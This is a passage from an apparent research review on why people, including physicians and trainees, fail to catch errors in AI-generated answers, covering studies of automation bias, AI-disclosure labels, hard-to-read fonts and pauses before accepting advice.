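- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, as a stomach bug

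In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the 20 physicians missed an average of about two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Each error was missed by at least 13 of them, and the ketoacidosis by 15. With so few participants, 13 misses out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 43% to 82%, so the study shows that such misses are common but not exactly how common.

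Only one physician corrected all four errors. This person may have been unusually careful, but luck could also explain the result. If all 20 physicians had the same one-in-three chance of catching each error, there would be about a one-in-five chance that at least one of them caught all four.

Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without any edits, and at least 13 missed the error in it. So at least four physicians edited each faulty draft but left the error in. A supervisor who saw their edits might reasonably assume that they had checked the reply.

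In a survey afterwards, 95% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were helpful, 90% that they were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. Only 70% agreed that they were accurate, so at least a fifth of the group found the drafts trustworthy without agreeing that they were accurate.

### Were these misses semantic illusions?

Readers probably missed the four errors for different reasons. Reading a misspelt medication name as the correct one is much like reading Moses and thinking of Noah. But a physician who hadn't kept up with vaccination guidance would have had no correct fact to compare the outdated advice with.

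In the other two drafts, the main fault was something the reply failed to recognise. To catch it, the physician had to work out what the patient's symptoms meant and then compare that with the draft. The reply about the stomach bug seems plausible because a stomach virus is a common reason for a child to be sick. Strong expectations could make an expert miss the error here, because the expert has seen many children with a stomach virus and few with ketoacidosis.

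Biro and colleagues suggest that physicians may miss errors because they rely too heavily on automated tools, assume that the draft agrees with their own view, or fail to think of another diagnosis when one already seems plausible. They also suggest that tiredness and heavy workloads may make physicians less careful. Counting the errors left in the replies can't show which of these was responsible.

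The study also can't show that AI made matters worse, because it included no drafts by human colleagues for comparison. Physicians might miss just as many errors in a reply that a nurse had written. Some may have noticed a weakness in a draft but judged the reply good enough, which the study would count as a miss because it scored the text they sent. They may also have taken less care than usual because no real patient would read the reply, although in a busy clinic they might have had less time for each one.

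Biro and colleagues also think the 14 sound drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant. If so, the miss rate could be higher in practice, where errors are probably rarer. A tool that made significant errors in four of every 18 replies would be unlikely to stay in use for long. To test this, researchers would have to vary how common the errors are and count how often physicians "correct" something that was right.

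### What does 55% accuracy mean?

Zhou, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating AI into clinical education*, measured both kinds of mistake. They had ChatGPT-4o answer 386 questions from a mock exam in general medicine. Senior doctors checked the responses and found a wrong answer or a flawed explanation in 87, all of which the researchers counted as hallucinations. Then 137 trainee general practitioners at four Chinese hospitals judged a selection of the responses, half of them wrong. The researchers held the sessions in groups to stop the trainees from looking anything up.

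Their average accuracy was 55%. It would be easy to take this to mean that they caught 55% of the errors, but someone who guessed would score 50%. The trainees typically accepted 86% of the right responses and 74% of the wrong ones, so they caught only about a quarter of the errors. (Zhou and colleagues use the terms differently, calling it a hit to accept a right answer and a false alarm to accept a wrong one.)

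With hits and false alarms counted as in the Moses experiments, H is 0.26 and F is 0.14, which gives:

d′ ≈ −0.64 − (−1.08) = 0.44

c ≈ −½ [−0.64 + (−1.08)] = 0.86

The published d′ is slightly lower, at 0.39. Speckmann and Unkelbach's students had a d′ of about 0.98 and a c of 0.76 on their trivia questions. The trainees leaned towards acceptance about as strongly as the students did, but were much worse at telling right responses from wrong ones. More suspicion alone wouldn't have solved the problem, because with a d′ of 0.39 and a neutral threshold, they would have caught 58% of the errors but also rejected 42% of the right responses.

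Much of this was probably ignorance, since the exam was for attending physicians and the participants were still trainees, aged 26 on average. Zhou and colleagues didn't check which of the facts the trainees knew. They also excluded five questionnaires "with all correct answers". This could mean that those trainees marked everything as correct, in which case excluding them makes the group look more critical than it was, or that they judged everything correctly, in which case it makes the group look less able.

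Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) misreport one of the study's figures in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, writing that the trainees' accuracy dropped to 44.2% in complex clinical scenarios. In the original study, 44.2% is ChatGPT-4o's accuracy on the clinical-practice part of the exam, after the experts had checked its answers.

The trainees did find the clinical-practice part harder, since both their accuracy and their sensitivity were lower there. But accuracy can also fall because more of the responses are wrong, even if the trainees' skill stays the same. Suppose a trainee accepts 86% of right responses and 74% of wrong ones. If a quarter of the responses are wrong, the trainee will judge 71% correctly. If three-quarters are wrong, the figure falls to 41%. ChatGPT-4o made more errors on questions that required more complex reasoning, so the trainees probably saw more wrong responses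 there. This may be why their accuracy fell as the questions became more complex even though their sensitivity rose.

*Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model* cites a finding by Waldock and colleagues that medical students identified AI errors with 56% accuracy even after specific training. Here too, we can't tell whether that is close to guessing without knowing what share of the material was wrong.

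### Does experience help when the advice is wrong?

Research on automation bias, the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them, gives a more direct comparison of novices and experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms. Each came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI system, although the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how many mammograms the radiologists rated correctly:

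| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, experience made almost no difference. When they were wrong, more experienced radiologists did better, but even the very experienced ones misjudged more than half of the mammograms. This is clear evidence that experience helps people resist bad advice, but only indirect evidence about fluent text, because the radiologists were judging images rather than checking sentences for errors.

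Other findings also favour specialists. In a pilot study by Micocci and colleagues (2021), cited by Zhou and colleagues, most general practitioners did not reject an AI system's wrong diagnosis of a skin lesion, but those who knew dermatology did better. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often.

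That review also describes a simulated diagnostic study with 223 healthcare professionals, in which wrong advice lowered their accuracy below its starting level. The review reports that correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely. This presumably refers to the odds, because anyone already right more than a tenth of the time couldn't become ten times as likely to be right. A tenfold rise in the odds would raise a person's accuracy from 50% to 91%.

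Training in using AI doesn't seem to fully protect physicians from its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Some received advice without errors, and others received advice into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant mistakes. Those exposed to the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

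We couldn't tell from the size of the gap between the groups how much harm the bad advice did. The trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, explains that the comparison group received error-free advice, so part of the gap may have come from good advice raising scores rather than bad advice lowering them. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped.

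Physicians may sense that an answer is poor and still fail to improve on it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians tried to diagnose rare blood diseases, then tried again after seeing a language model's response. When the response was biased, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse. They also tended to rate these responses as neutral or negative, so they had apparently noticed some difference in quality. Beucler and colleagues similarly found lower confidence in people who fell for the Moses illusion. However, an unchanged answer could mean that the physician had sensibly ignored the model. The estimate is also very imprecise, with an odds ratio anywhere from 6 to nearly 5,900.

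This evidence does not show that polished writing makes experts less vigilant. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language increases automation bias, but found no study that had tested this directly. In *Eclipsing Expertise*, Essaied, Mellouli and Khoury (2026) propose an experiment that could test it by giving experts the same analysis, with the same logical error, in more or less fluent wording. They have no results yet.

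### Which part of expertise does the work?

Experts may catch an error because they know the relevant fact, know where errors tend to occur, or have a routine for checking. Cantor and Marsh's experiment gives the clearest evidence that knowing the fact helps, because the students' advantage depended on whether a question came from their own field. Very experienced radiologists could have had any of the three advantages, so their results don't show which one helped.

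Knowing where errors tend to occur seems to affect mostly how suspicious people are. Zhou and colleagues' trainees applied a stricter standard in the clinical-practice part of the exam, where ChatGPT-4o had been least accurate, but they were also worse there at telling right responses from wrong ones. Trainees who often used AI were stricter too, although only about 8% of the group reported frequent use. This kind of suspicion is most useful if it leads someone to look up the answer, which the trainees couldn't do.

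Where people think errors occur also depends on which errors they have caught. When Shoufan and Esmaeil asked 63 computer engineering students about hallucinations they had come across, problems with sources were among the most common complaints. Shoufan and Esmaeil think this is partly because students can easily check whether a source exists but need more knowledge to detect flawed reasoning. A student could therefore learn to distrust a chatbot's references while still trusting explanations that are wrong just as often.

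A checking routine can help people who haven't noticed anything wrong. One of these students had received code for an Arduino, a small programmable circuit board, that looked correct but didn't work when tested. But only 46% of the students' comments about how they identify hallucinations described any verification, and about 30% of those involved returning to the same model, for example to ask the question again. The other comments described relying on impressions, such as an answer not making sense. The students were reporting their own habits, and the survey didn't measure how many errors they caught.

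Checking routines also miss some errors. In Wen and colleagues' study, wrong programs often passed the simple tests that evaluators wrote for them. A lawyer who looks up every case a chatbot cites will find out if one doesn't exist, but has to read the real cases to learn whether they support the argument. People may be more likely to skip this slower check, since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

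## Does an AI label make people read more closely?

People with a routine for checking text still need a reason to use it. A label identifying the text as AI-generated could give them one, and such labels are becoming more common. Chinese rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025, according to *See, trust, and interact* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2026).

If the earlier answer about penicillin were labeled "AI-generated", a reader might trust it less, spend longer on it, or notice that it credits Pasteur instead of Fleming. A label could have any one of these effects without the others. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* that research on AI labels in news has dealt almost entirely with trust and credibility, which leaves open whether labels help readers catch more errors.

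A label could make readers more vigilant, because they know that chatbots make mistakes. It could also make them put in less effort, either because they presume that a machine has its facts right or because they think the text isn't worth reading carefully. Each response should leave a different pattern:

| What the reader thinks | Trust | Time spent on the text | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
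| This may contain mistakes | Lower | Longer | More |
| A machine will have the facts right | Higher | Shorter | Fewer |
| This isn't worth my time | Lower | Shorter | Fewer |

Lower trust is compatible with both careful and careless reading, so a study that measures only trust can't show which one a label produces.

### How much does a label lower trust?

Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that people judged headlines labelled as AI-generated to be less accurate and were less willing to share them. According to the summary in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026), this happened whether a headline was true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written it. Altay and Gilardi thought readers took the label to mean that AI had produced the headline without human supervision.

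A label that lowers belief in true and false headlines alike makes people more suspicious in general. It would help them tell the two apart only if it lowered belief in false headlines more than in true ones.

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Label Effects*, separated the label from the real author in the same way, using answers to health questions. Health professionals had written some of the answers and GPT-4o the others. Forty people without medical training each read 12 answers, labelled as human-authored or AI-generated regardless of who had written them, and rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 5. Nobody saw the same answer under both labels. These were the average ratings:

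| Real author | "Human" label | "AI" label |
|---|---:|---:|
| Health professional | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4o | 3.92 | 3.78 |

The AI label lowered trust by 0.13 points on average, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. Participants trusted GPT-4o's answers 0.23 points more than the professionals'. If every label had been correct, they would still have trusted the AI's answers slightly more (3.78 against 3.67). Sun and colleagues write that the real author had a smaller effect than the label, and the p-values in their text differ from those in their table. The averages agree with the table, which shows a larger effect for the real author.

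An earlier study, *Understanding trust toward human versus AI-generated health information* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2025), found the same pattern in a survey of 142 people and a laboratory study of 40. This laboratory study and the later one share two researchers, have the same number of participants and use the same combinations of author and label, so they may describe the same 40 people. It is safer not to count them as independent evidence.

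The earlier study also recorded participants' heart activity, skin conductance and skin temperature. Heart rate variability and skin temperature differed with the label. A computer model using these signals and eye movements could distinguish high trust from low trust with 73% accuracy. Readers' reactions to a label evidently go beyond their questionnaire ratings, but changes in heart rate variability or skin temperature don't show that readers checked any claims.

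*Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) describes an experiment by Köbis and Mossink (2021) in which a warning about possible AI authorship lowered people's trust in the texts but did not help them recognise the AI-written ones. The paper suggests that people judge authorship and credibility separately.

### Where do readers look?

If lower trust led to closer reading, people should look at the text for longer. In the 2026 health study, participants looked more often at the label when it named a human author and more often at the answer when the label named an AI. Sun and colleagues interpret this as closer scrutiny of answers labelled as AI-written.

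Participants saw no unlabelled answers, so the AI label may have made them read more, or the human label may have reassured them enough to read less. Looking at an answer more often also doesn't necessarily mean checking it better. In Reder and Kusbit's experiments, readers spent, if anything, longer on the wrong names they missed.

Prajod and colleagues did include unlabelled texts. They recruited 40 people from a research campus to read 12 short news articles that ChatGPT had edited or largely written. Everyone read the first four without a label. For the other eight, one group saw a one-line label and the other a detailed label, which explained what the AI had done, mentioned a human editor and gave an address for reporting errors. Their two 2026 papers appear to describe the same experiment, one covering trust and the other eye movements:

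| | No label | One-line label | Detailed label |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trust in the article (maximum 15) | 10.26 | 10.43 | 9.94 |
| Would subscribe to the outlet | 50% | 44% | 28% |
| Sources checked per article | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Time spent looking (no label = 100) | 100 | 110 | 93 |

The one-line label made people look longer without lowering their trust, while the detailed label lowered trust somewhat but did not make them look longer. The drop in trust and the increase in looking time from no label to one line were significant only for lifestyle articles. Across all the articles, the only significant difference in looking time was between the two kinds of label.

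Readers may have looked longer because the short label puzzled them. The difference was clearest for articles that the AI had only edited, where the one-line label vaguely mentioned "an extra layer" of editing. One participant doubted that their mother would understand it. Prajod and colleagues suggest that readers searched the article for signs of what the AI had done. Such readers pay more attention, but they are looking for clumsy phrasing or a change of style, so they could still miss a false date in a fluent sentence.

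The increase in source-checking also has problems as evidence of vigilance, though it looks stronger. After each article, participants could use a token to see its source, and they believed their tokens were limited. The unlabelled articles always came first, so anyone who saved tokens for later would have checked more of the labelled ones even if the label had no effect. The most common reason people gave for using a token was interest in the topic. Eight said they had used one because they had reached the last article, and only four mentioned the use of AI. A token also showed only the source article's headline and its publisher's logo, which would rarely expose a wrong detail.

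In June 2025, Chen and colleagues tested 60 students aged 15 to 18 at a school in Henan, China. The students looked at social media replies from AI accounts and news posts illustrated with AI-generated images. One group saw no labels, one saw simple labels and one saw more detailed labels. On the news posts, the detailed label also included a request to judge the image carefully.

The simple label had opposite effects on trust in the two kinds of material. It made students trust the AI accounts more, and more willing to interact with them, but it lowered their trust in the news. That makes sense if they wanted company from the replies, which responded to personal feelings or social events, and facts from the news. The average time they spent looking also depended on the material:

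| | No label | Simple label | Detailed label |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Replies from AI accounts | 1.70 s | 1.35 s | 1.17 s |
| News posts with AI images | 2.52 s | 2.81 s | 2.26 s |

For the news posts, the results with the simple label fit the vigilance prediction, since trust fell and looking time rose. Chen and colleagues interpret the students' attention to the text beside the image as a degree of "fact-checking awareness". But the label added only about 0.3 seconds, which is enough for another glance but hardly enough to check a claim. With the detailed label, students spent less time on the posts than with no label at all, even though it included a warning to be careful. They were also less willing to share the posts, which fits the idea that some readers decide a labelled text isn't worth their time.

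For the replies, students who saw the simple label looked more at details such as the account's name, but attention to the comments themselves did not differ reliably between the groups.

Half of the news posts were false. If a label helped students spot false news, it should have lowered their trust in the false posts more than in the true ones. The main results combine true and false posts, so they can't show whether this happened.

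### Do readers catch more errors?

Flores Cruz's doctoral dissertation, *Detecting Error in AI-Generated Text* (2026), measured error detection directly. Participants read AI-generated explanatory passages, some of which contained inconsistencies. In research of this kind, an internal inconsistency conflicts with another part of the same text, as when an answer dates the discovery of penicillin to 1928 in one paragraph and 1938 in the next. An external one conflicts with what the reader already knows, as the claim about Pasteur does. Only external inconsistencies resemble the Moses illusion, while internal ones are closer to Cook's story about the cello that became a violin.

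In the first experiment, participants were told that a human had written the passages, that an AI had written them, or nothing about the author. Each person was assigned to one of these conditions and saw only one kind of inconsistency. The attribution had no significant effect on the proportion of errors they caught, their sensitivity or their response bias. In an exploratory analysis, reading comprehension and working memory did predict how well people detected errors.

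Most surprisingly, the AI label didn't measurably change response bias. If the label had simply made people suspicious, they should have flagged more details, including correct ones. The lower trust found in the other studies apparently doesn't make people more ready to object, or the effect is too small for this experiment to detect.

That scale is hard to judge because the dissertation's abstract gives neither the number of participants nor the detection rates, but other studies allow a rough estimate. In Speckmann and Unkelbach's first experiment, the proportion of distorted questions that people flagged had a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points. If an AI label raised detection by a fifth of a standard deviation, the same size as its effect on trust in the 2026 health study, readers would catch about five more errors in every 100. An experiment would need nearly 400 people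 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, which is a lot for a dissertation. With 30 people in each group, it would have the same chance of detecting a difference of about 17 points. So the null result is reasonable evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a small one.

The task may also have hidden an effect of the label. People who have to report inconsistencies already know that the text may contain some, whoever wrote it. A label could affect how carefully people read more when nobody has asked them to look for mistakes. But it could make them read either more or less carefully, so we can't assume that labels work better outside the laboratory.

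Opposite reactions could also cancel out. If the label made half the participants more careful and the other half less careful, the average hit rate might not change. Hit rates would then vary more among people who saw the AI label than among those who didn't, which researchers could check in data like these.

Some eye-movement evidence, mainly from short labels on news, supports the prediction that labels make readers more vigilant. Similar evidence from the detailed labels in Henan supports the prediction that labels reduce readers' effort. Error-detection results so far support neither prediction. The most reasonable reading is that a label has little effect on how many errors people catch, but one dissertation can't establish that.

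A better test would give people a long generated answer to a question they cared about, with a few planted errors and no instruction to look for them. Some would see an AI label, some a human label and some none. Researchers would record trust, eye movements and objections to both true and false details from the same readers, then check who had known the correct facts. They should also keep people who overlook the label in the analysis. Prajod and colleagues excluded six of their 40 participants for missing it in at least one session, although the instructions told everyone to read it. Excluding them makes sense in a study of how people respond to a label they have seen, but many of a publisher's readers will never look at it. Several participants compared the detailed version of the label to the cookie notices that people accept without reading.

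### Does it help to slow the text down?

In the second experiment, Flores Cruz varied how fast the words appeared instead of their supposed author. Participants received the text at 100, 300 or 600 words per minute. Ordinary silent reading is around 250. Research on attitudes to computer systems suggests that people would prefer a faster chatbot, but cognitive psychology suggests that they would understand less of what it wrote.

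People caught significantly more errors at 100 words per minute than at 600, but they were also more willing to flag things in general, and their ability to tell errors from correct text did not differ reliably between the two speeds. Similarly, in most of Kamas and colleagues' experiments, readers caught more distorted questions but became little or no better at telling them from undistorted ones.

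An invented example shows why this gain is limited. Suppose an answer contains 100 details, five of them false, and readers have a sensitivity (d′) of 1 whether they read quickly or slowly. When they read quickly, they are reluctant to object, with a response bias (c) of 0.8. When they read slowly, they object more readily, and c falls to 0.4.

| | Fast text | Slow text |
|---|---:|---:|
| False details caught, out of 5 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
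| Correct details questioned, out of 95 | 9.2 | 17.5 |

Readers of the slow text catch 0.8 more errors but raise about eight more false alarms, or roughly ten for each extra error caught. The slow text is therefore worth using only if readers can check each suspected error quickly.

Flores Cruz concludes that the results support the cognitive view, but they support it only in part. People who understand a text less well should become worse at telling its errors from its correct details, and that did not reliably happen. The fast text may have left people too little time to act on a doubt, so they flagged less of everything. Sensitivity may also have fallen by too little for the experiment to detect.

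The speed didn't affect participants' attitudes toward AI, so slower text didn't seem to annoy them. But a 500-word answer takes five minutes to appear at the slowest speed and 50 seconds at the fastest, and people waiting for an answer to their own question may be less patient.

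## Does making text harder to read help?

Flores Cruz slowed readers down by controlling how fast the words appeared. A hard-to-read font also slows readers, but it might help for a different reason. In *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, Song and Schwarz suggest that the ease of reading that makes repeated statements seem truer also makes a text feel familiar, so people scrutinise it less. They suggest this happens even when the text is easy to read only because the print is clear. A hard-to-read font should therefore make the Ark question feel less familiar, so that readers look again and notice Moses.

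On this view, the overlap between Moses and Noah is only one of several things that make the question feel familiar. Clear print or clear speech would also help to hide the error. The theory predicts a drawback as well, because a hard-to-read font will make correct sentences feel less familiar too.

### The Ark question in Brush Script

Song and Schwarz gave 32 students two questions, either in black Arial or in grey Brush Script, a typeface that imitates handwriting. Other students had rated Arial 6.8 out of 7 for ease of reading and Brush Script 4.2, so the harder font was awkward but legible. The instructions warned that some questions might be faulty, gave an example and asked students to answer "can't say" to any they found. The students first answered a question with no error, about cuckoo clocks and pocket knives, which Lee and colleagues later used in their fishy-smelling booth, and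 then answered the Ark question.

In a second experiment, 60 students answered the same sound question and one about what swallowed Joshua in the biblical story. (It was Jonah who was swallowed.)

| Answer | Easy font | Hard font |
|---|---:|---:|
| Moses question: "two" | 88% (15 of 17) | 53% (8 of 15) |
| Moses question: "can't say" | 6% (1 of 17) | 40% (6 of 15) |
| Sound question, same students: "Switzerland" | 88% (15 of 17) | 53% (8 of 15) |
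| Joshua question: "whale" or "fish" | 47% (14 of 30) | 23% (7 of 30) |
| Joshua question: "can't say" | 23% (7 of 30) | 40% (12 of 30) |
| Sound question, same students: "Switzerland" | 63% (19 of 30) | 50% (15 of 30) |

In the first experiment, the hard font reduced correct answers to the question without an error by exactly as much as it reduced illusory answers to the faulty one. In the second, illusory answers fell reliably, but the rise in "can't say" answers and the drop in "Switzerland" answers could both have been due to chance. When Song and Schwarz combined the two experiments, all these differences were reliable.

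They argue that extra attention to the words can't explain the results, because it would not have made people worse at the sound question. This argument depends on the evidence that people did get worse, which comes mainly from 32 people. In the first experiment, four students with the hard font answered the sound question with a country other than Switzerland, compared with one student with the easy font. Students who doubted their first answer should have said "don't know" more often, but it's less obvious why they would name another country. Some may have misread the question or answered carelessly. Carelessness is a poor explanation for the Moses result, though, since the number of students who answered "can't say" rose from one to six.

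The samples are small enough for a single answer to matter. Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, gives a p-value of 0.049 for the drop in illusory answers to the Moses question. Each experiment also had only one faulty question and no test of whether the students knew the relevant facts. A third of the students said they didn't know the answer to the Joshua question, so many probably lacked the knowledge to spot the error.

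### Attempts to repeat the result

In 2024, four students at the University of California, San Diego repeated the Moses experiment online with 52 people. They excluded one who did not know that Noah built the Ark. In the easy font, 92% answered "two", compared with 69% in the hard font (Kwon, 2024, *Replication of Study 1 by Song & Schwartz (2008, Social Cognition)*). Only three people with the hard font wrote "can't say", but another four showed in other ways that they had noticed the error, such as by writing that Moses didn't build the Ark. Counting those answers, 27% noticed the error in the hard font and 4% in the easy one.

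This time, the hard font did no measurable harm. Slightly more people answered "Switzerland" in the hard font (58%) than in the easy one (50%), but with 26 people in each group, the true effect could be anything from a drop of 19 percentage points to a rise of 35. The project was coursework without peer review, and its main result is borderline. The published p-value is 0.04, but the exact test gives 0.075.

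A much larger test appears in an appendix to Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*. In 2012, the researchers gave a packet of surveys to 539 people waiting for the Fourth of July fireworks in Boston. The third question was the Ark question, in a normal or a hard-to-read font. The illusion was almost equally common in both:

| Faulty question | People | Warned about faulty questions? | Illusion, easy font | Illusion, hard font |
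|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Moses, 2008 | 32 | Yes | 88% | 53% |
| Joshua, 2008 | 60 | Yes | 47% | 23% |
| Moses, San Diego | 51 | Yes | 92% | 69% |
| Moses, Boston | 539 | No | 69% | 66% |

The Boston difference has a margin of error of about eight points, which rules out an effect close to the size of the original. The average of the three small experiments, weighted by their precision, is a drop of 26 points, with a margin of error of 14. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between that average and the Boston result.

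The warning might explain why the San Diego and Boston results differ. When people already know that questions can be faulty, a hard font may give them enough doubt to object, and a "can't say" option makes objecting easy. The Boston participants had neither the warning nor that option. The other possibility is that small studies exaggerate effects, because researchers and journals tend to publish the ones with positive results. That is less likely for the San Diego project, since the students registered their plan in advance and posted the result as an assignment. A large experiment that varied both the font and the warning, with dozens of questions, would settle the matter. Until then, the Boston result is the better guide to ordinary reading, where nobody has just explained what a faulty question looks like.

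### Does difficulty make people think harder?

The font experiments draw on a broader theory that people reason more carefully when text is hard to read. Its best-known support comes from Alter and colleagues (2007), who gave 40 Princeton students three problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people say 10. Students solved an average of 1.90 of the three problems in a normal font and 2.45 in a hard-to-read one.

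Meyer and colleagues pooled this study with 16 attempts to repeat it, covering 7,367 people. The average score was 1.43 in the normal font and 1.42 in the hard one. They also traced the original result to a single problem, about machines that make widgets. Four of 20 students solved it in the normal font, and 16 of 20 in the hard one. Of 300 other Princeton students, half solved it. If half of the students with the normal font had solved it too, the original difference would have been far from statistically significant.

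The hard font didn't help even people who were capable of solving the problems, though one defence of the theory is that extra thought helps only them. Meyer and colleagues looked at 2,145 people who got all three problems right after learning that the tempting answers were wrong. Before that hint, they had averaged 2.46 correct answers in the normal font and 2.45 in the hard one. In the four studies that recorded time, people took slightly longer with the hard font (53 seconds against 50), but the extra time didn't improve their answers.

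Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated well-known psychology experiments, tested whether making text harder to read helps people solve logic problems. FORRT's *Overcoming intuition*, an entry in a database of replications, gives the effect as −0.03 standard deviations, compared with 0.64 in the original study. The range of uncertainty is −0.08 to 0.01, so any benefit is probably very small.

Hard-to-read fonts could still help with the Moses question even if they don't help with arithmetic and logic. The bat-and-ball problem has to be worked out, whereas a reader who stops at "Moses" only has to remember Noah. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2021), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, included a closer comparison, verbal problems that need no mathematics. The font made no difference to these either. In a second experiment, however, an instruction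 to pay attention and reflect substantially raised the number of correct answers. So more thought would have helped with the verbal problems, but the hard font evidently didn't produce it.

Trippas, Handley and Verde (2014), in *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning*, point out that Alter and colleagues and their early critics measured only the share of correct answers, which can't separate sensitivity from response bias. Song and Schwarz's results have the same weakness, and a single question without an error is not enough to fix it.

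Korn, Ries and colleagues (2017) found some evidence that a hard font makes people less easily swayed by how a choice is worded. Two studies showed no reliable effect, but in a preregistered study of 732 people, the hard font reduced the influence of wording in one well-known scenario. Meyer and colleagues thought hard fonts might at least help people remember what they read, but *Recognition of Studied Words in Perceptual Disfluent Sans Forgetica Font* cites a later meta-analysis of 25 articles, with 3,135 participants, that found no effect on recall.

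### The price of each error caught

Suppose the 2008 results are right after all, and that they apply to ordinary reading. Whether the hard font is worth using then depends on how rare errors are. Let *p* be the share of details that are false, ΔH the rise in the share of false details the reader catches, and ΔF the rise in the share of correct details the reader doubts. Then:

extra doubts per extra error caught = [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × (ΔF / ΔH)

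The first factor is 1 in an experiment where half the questions are faulty. It is 49 in a text where 2% of the details are false, because that text has 49 correct details for every false one.

To fill in the rest, assume that a reader treats each detail as the students treated a question. Noticing the faulty question counts as catching an error, and failing to answer "Switzerland" counts as doubting a correct detail. For a text with 1,000 details, 20 of them false, the hard font then has these effects:

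| Rates taken from | Extra errors caught | Extra correct details doubted | Doubts per error caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Moses experiment, 2008 | 6.8 | 342 | 50 |
| Joshua experiment, 2008 | 3.3 | 131 | 39 |
| San Diego replication | 4.6 | None measured | None measured |

If the reader spends half a minute on each doubt, checking 50 doubts to find one extra error takes 25 minutes. That might be acceptable for a contract or a dosage chart, but hardly for a travel plan.

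Counting every lost "Switzerland" as a doubt is probably too harsh, because no student in the 2008 study called the sound question faulty in either font. A strict count would therefore find no false alarms, but only 45 students saw the question in the hard font, and zero out of 45 is compatible with a true rate of about 6%. Given the average gain in detection from the two experiments, that rate would mean about 13 false alarms per extra error caught. The San Diego result doesn't rule out an increase in false alarms either. If the true increase there was five points, readers would doubt 11 correct details for each extra error they caught.

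All these figures are based on the assumption that the font helps readers notice errors. If the Boston results are more accurate, readers gain almost nothing from Brush Script, and the text is still harder to read.

Song and Schwarz also expect the effect to disappear when people recognise that the font is causing the difficulty. Users of a chatbot that always answered in a hard-to-read font would soon recognise this.

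### Pausing before accepting an answer

A pause gives people time to think without making the words harder to read. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) tested pauses with a simulated AI assistant that was right 71% of the time. Participants chose between two answers to a school science question, saw the assistant's choice and its stated confidence, and then made a final decision. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. Each person did this 30 times, and each version of the experiment had 30 people.

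In a related task, doctors who initially disagreed with the assistant still accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore added a pause only when a participant's trust rose above 8. The participant saw the assistant's answer, read a request to consider it carefully and had to wait ten seconds before deciding. These participants accepted fewer wrong answers and made more accurate decisions than people who had no pause.

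The request may explain part of the benefit, since a similar instruction helped Sirota and colleagues' participants. A more important limitation is that everyone had already given their own answer, and the analysis covers only cases where the assistant disagreed with it. The pause therefore helped people keep a correct answer they had already given. In a semantic illusion, the reader hasn't thought of Noah, and looking at "Moses" for ten seconds may not bring Noah to mind.

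A delay before the answer was less useful. When participants' trust was low, some saw a ten-second message that the AI was thinking before they got its answer. Srinivasan and Thomason hoped this would stop people from rejecting good advice, but it had little effect. The two delays had different aims and were used at different levels of trust, so the experiment doesn't rule out that a delay before the answer could help people catch errors.

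When errors are rare, even short pauses can take minutes for each error caught. If each chatbot answer contains ten details and 2% of all details are false, about 18 answers in 100 will contain at least one error. A ten-second pause after every answer adds nearly 17 minutes per 100 answers. If it helps the reader catch the error in one faulty answer in ten (an invented figure), each error caught takes about nine minutes, not counting time spent on false alarms. Pausing only when trust is high would reduce this time, but Srinivasan and Thomason could not reliably tell from people's behaviour how much they trusted the assistant, and had to keep asking them.

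People also tend to dislike the designs that work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research on making users stop and consider why an AI suggestion might be wrong. It reports that the versions that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones users found frustrating or cumbersome. *Is That Clear?* (2026) similarly notes that encouraging deliberation can reduce over-reliance but lower users' ratings. A company that chooses between designs by customer preference could easily discard the more protective one.

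### Watching an answer unfold

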